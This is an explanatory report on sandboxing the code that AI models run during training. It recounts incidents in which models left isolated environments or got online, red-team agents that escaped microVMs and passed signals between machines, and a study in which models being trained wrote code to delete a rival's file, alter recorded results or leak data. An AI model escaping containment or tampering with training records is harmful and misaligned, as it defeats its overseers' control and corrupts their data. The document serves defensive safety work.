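*MuninAI* (2026), a system that writes code for research groups, labels its code in a similar way. It runs Python in a sandbox, compiles C++ and checks R for common mistakes, then marks each result as executed, compiled or linted. Fixed rules, rather than the model, choose the check for each language, because the model would have an incentive to pick the easiest one. MuninAI also turns on the sandbox before the first import, since importing a Python module runs its top-level code. A training pipeline that imports a file before isolating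 it runs that code outside the sandbox.

### When a sandbox fails

In July 2026, OpenAI models left an isolated test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold in August, after the two-week pause. OpenAI says stronger isolation and other safeguards came at significant cost and delayed its research.

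A sandbox can also fail if someone misconfigures it. OpenAI says Irregular, a company that tests its models, reported such a case in July. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a wrong setting in the test environment gave them access.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* that another OpenAI model got online during a training run on September 20 because of a badly configured server. OpenAI paused its most advanced training for 11 days. In October it announced that these models would no longer use the live web in training. They now search and browse cached pages stored inside the company's systems. OpenAI said that alignment research, monitoring and internet security are not yet good enough for live access, and it plans to keep the rule until they improve.

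The cached web doesn't isolate the models completely, because some connections have to stay open for running and monitoring the tests. OpenAI therefore had teams of its strongest models attack the new setup, using hundreds of billions of tokens. Some escaped from microVMs, and others found ways to pass signals between machines that should have been separate. The new setup isolates the models with several barriers in case one fails, which OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* calls "defense in depth".

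OpenAI sent fixes to several open-source projects, including the Linux kernel and gVisor, the tool that Chen and colleagues chose for the Codex sandbox in 2021. Constantin reports that the agents found no easy way to escape without the monitors noticing, but that OpenAI expects future models to find flaws it doesn't know about. Anthropic had cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations two weeks earlier.

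How strong a sandbox needs to be depends on what runs inside it. A container with no network access is reasonable for running a fixed set of short public functions. A leading model that can write new attacks and try them for hours needs much stronger isolation, as well as monitoring.

### Harmful code during training

A model doesn't have to be that capable to write harmful code during training. *The Missing Half* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the one behind *Thyme*) trained eight models with 4 to 14 billion weights on ordinary programming problems. At each step, the model wrote a program, and the system ran it to calculate the reward. The researchers added instructions, hints or background information to the prompt and checked whether the model's programs did anything harmful.

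They wrote 108 prompts, 36 of each type. Prompts that gave only background might mention that a file recorded the model's accuracy and that the developers might abandon a model that did badly. In one illustrative case, the background described a rival team's model, and the model being trained wrote otherwise normal code that included a command to delete the rival's file.

With background alone, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote at least one harmful program in 74.4% of training runs, averaged over ten kinds of harm such as changing recorded results, filling the disk and sending out data. The other seven models did so in 3.3% to 29.2% of runs. Because one harmful program was enough to count a run as harmful, the share of programs that were harmful could be lower. In one longer run, with an explicit instruction to leak data, that share soon fell to a low level. The model tended to write the harmful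 code instead of a solution, and so lost the reward.

These results are weak evidence of how often this happens in normal training, because the researchers wrote the prompts to give the models a motive. But a motive can also come from the files a model reads, and coding agents read files all the time. When the researchers moved the background from the prompt into a file beside the programming problem, one Qwen3 model's score rose from 3.3% to 84.2% and another's from 5.8% to 69.2%.

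An operation filter on the exercises wouldn't have prevented any of this, because the exercises were harmless and the model wrote the harmful code. A scan of the model's programs would catch some deletions, but a program that changes a recorded accuracy opens and writes a file much as a legitimate one does. It is safer to keep the real records, model files and test data outside the sandbox, where the program can't reach them.

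Zhang and colleagues warn that a sandbox doesn't prevent every problem, because a program inside it can still slow training by using too much time, memory or disk space. They also found that SandboxFusion, an existing sandbox, allows network connections and local file access by default, and that several open-source projects for training models on code use no sandbox.

### What tight permissions leave out

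Strict isolation also limits what a model can practise. Without a network, it can't find out how the weather function behaves when a real server is slow, or install a package that nobody has downloaded in advance. Adding a cached copy of the web lets it practise only searching and reading.

*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) measured how much work remains possible under tight permissions. It applied restrictions like those that companies use to the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. In the strictest setting, the model had no administrator rights, could write only to its working folder and a few others, and could connect only to 205 listed addresses, most of them software sites.

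The team first ran the benchmark's own solutions under these rules, and 50 still passed. They wrote new solutions for another 32 tasks, usually by installing software in the working folder instead of the system folders. In total, 82 of the 89 tasks (92%) were solvable.

The other seven tasks explicitly require something the rules forbid:

| What the task requires | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Installing a program in a protected system folder | 2 |
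| Installing Python packages for the whole system | 2 |
| Putting settings and logs in protected system folders | 2 |
| Downloading a file from a site that isn't on the list | 1 |

Network limits alone made only one task impossible, but models ran into them more often than any other obstacle. These limits were also far looser than a sandbox with no network. The benchmark's solutions download files in 36 of the 89 tasks, so a pipeline that blocked all network access would have to supply those files in advance.

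Solvable tasks also became harder. Across 12 combinations of a model and the software that runs it, average success on the 82 solvable tasks fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. About five sixths of the extra failures came from the 32 tasks that needed a new solution. Success on those tasks fell from 70.3% to 54.5%, and their average cost rose to about 2.6 times what it had been. On the other 50, success fell from 73.8% to 71.8%, a drop within the range of random variation.

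Davidovich and colleagues tested finished models without training any, so their results show which tasks remain available but not what a model would learn from them. A model trained under these rules would get plenty of practice installing software without administrator rights, which is useful in companies that restrict their agents, but less practice setting up a server the ordinary way.

The tests may need changes too. In one task, models had to build a version of the database program SQLite. Many built it correctly in the working folder, but the original test checked a different location, so every attempt failed. With a corrected test, 80.6% of attempts passed. In reinforcement learning, the original test would have discouraged correct work.

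### A small team collecting input-output pairs

Suppose four researchers want to teach a small model to predict what functions return. They have a server with 16 processors and 200,000 public Python functions, of which 60,000 use files, the network or the operating system. They should filter functions that use these operations out of the exercises and run the rest in a simple sandbox.

The filter is justified because the outputs must be repeatable. It could combine an import allowlist with a ban on `open`. The sandbox is necessary because the filter will miss some file operations and some public code is malicious. If malware were as common among these functions as among the files Lozhkov and colleagues scanned, the set would contain about 18 malicious functions. A container with a time limit and no access to the network or private files would be adequate.

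Saving computer time is a weak reason to filter. The 140,000 remaining functions would take about 15 minutes to run at a tenth of a second each. Running the other 60,000 in fresh containers, with one second of set-up each, would add a little over an hour. The greater burden would be the team's work preparing suitable files and stand-ins for network services, which it may reasonably decide to skip.

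The team shouldn't extend the filter to its raw training text. The team should say in the published dataset's description that the exercises leave out system code, so nobody mistakes them for a sample of ordinary programming.

### A laboratory training a coding agent

A laboratory that wants an agent to repair projects and manage servers can't use an operation filter, because the filter would remove the work the agent is supposed to learn. The laboratory needs a strong sandbox instead, such as a microVM for each task, with packages, saved web pages and mock services prepared in advance. The scoring program and the training records belong outside the sandbox.

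The laboratory should assume one barrier will fail. OpenAI now designs its network controls so that breaking into one task or supporting service doesn't by itself give access to the internet or other internal networks. When a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning, OpenAI also requires monitoring of the model's written reasoning. A static check can help the monitors by flagging unusual commands without blocking them.

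Sandbox restrictions also need testing, since a setting that looks right may not work. Davidovich and colleagues' system tested them automatically before every run. It tried the forbidden operations, attempted some simple ways around the limits, and confirmed that permitted operations still worked. If a required check failed, it discarded the sandbox and started a new one.

The laboratory should run a reference solution for each task under the same permissions that the model will have. If no solution can pass, the laboratory can loosen the rules inside the disposable machine, change the task or drop it. Impossible tasks give a model a reason to look for ways around the sandbox. OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that reward a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

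### A developer releasing open weights

A developer who plans to publish a model's weights needs a sandbox during training for the same reasons, but the sandbox offers no protection after release. Anyone who downloads the model can connect it to a real computer and a live network. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats sandboxing as a measure for the research stage and lists protection against misuse separately, under external deployment. Anyone who runs published weights can switch off most of those misuse protections.

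For the training data, an operation filter would be a poor choice because it would make the model worse at everyday work, and an attacker could restore the missing skill with few resources. A topic filter on hacking material is more sensible, although the results for Kimi K3.1 Pro suggest a modest effect when a developer applies it late. The developer should therefore apply it first to the raw text and again to the worked examples and reinforcement learning tasks.

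Before releasing the model's weights, the developer should try to undo the filter by training a copy of the model on public security material, then measure how much hacking skill returns and how much the training cost. If a few thousand dollars of computing restores most of that skill, the developer should judge the release as if the filter weren't there. It can't recall the weights if that judgement is wrong.
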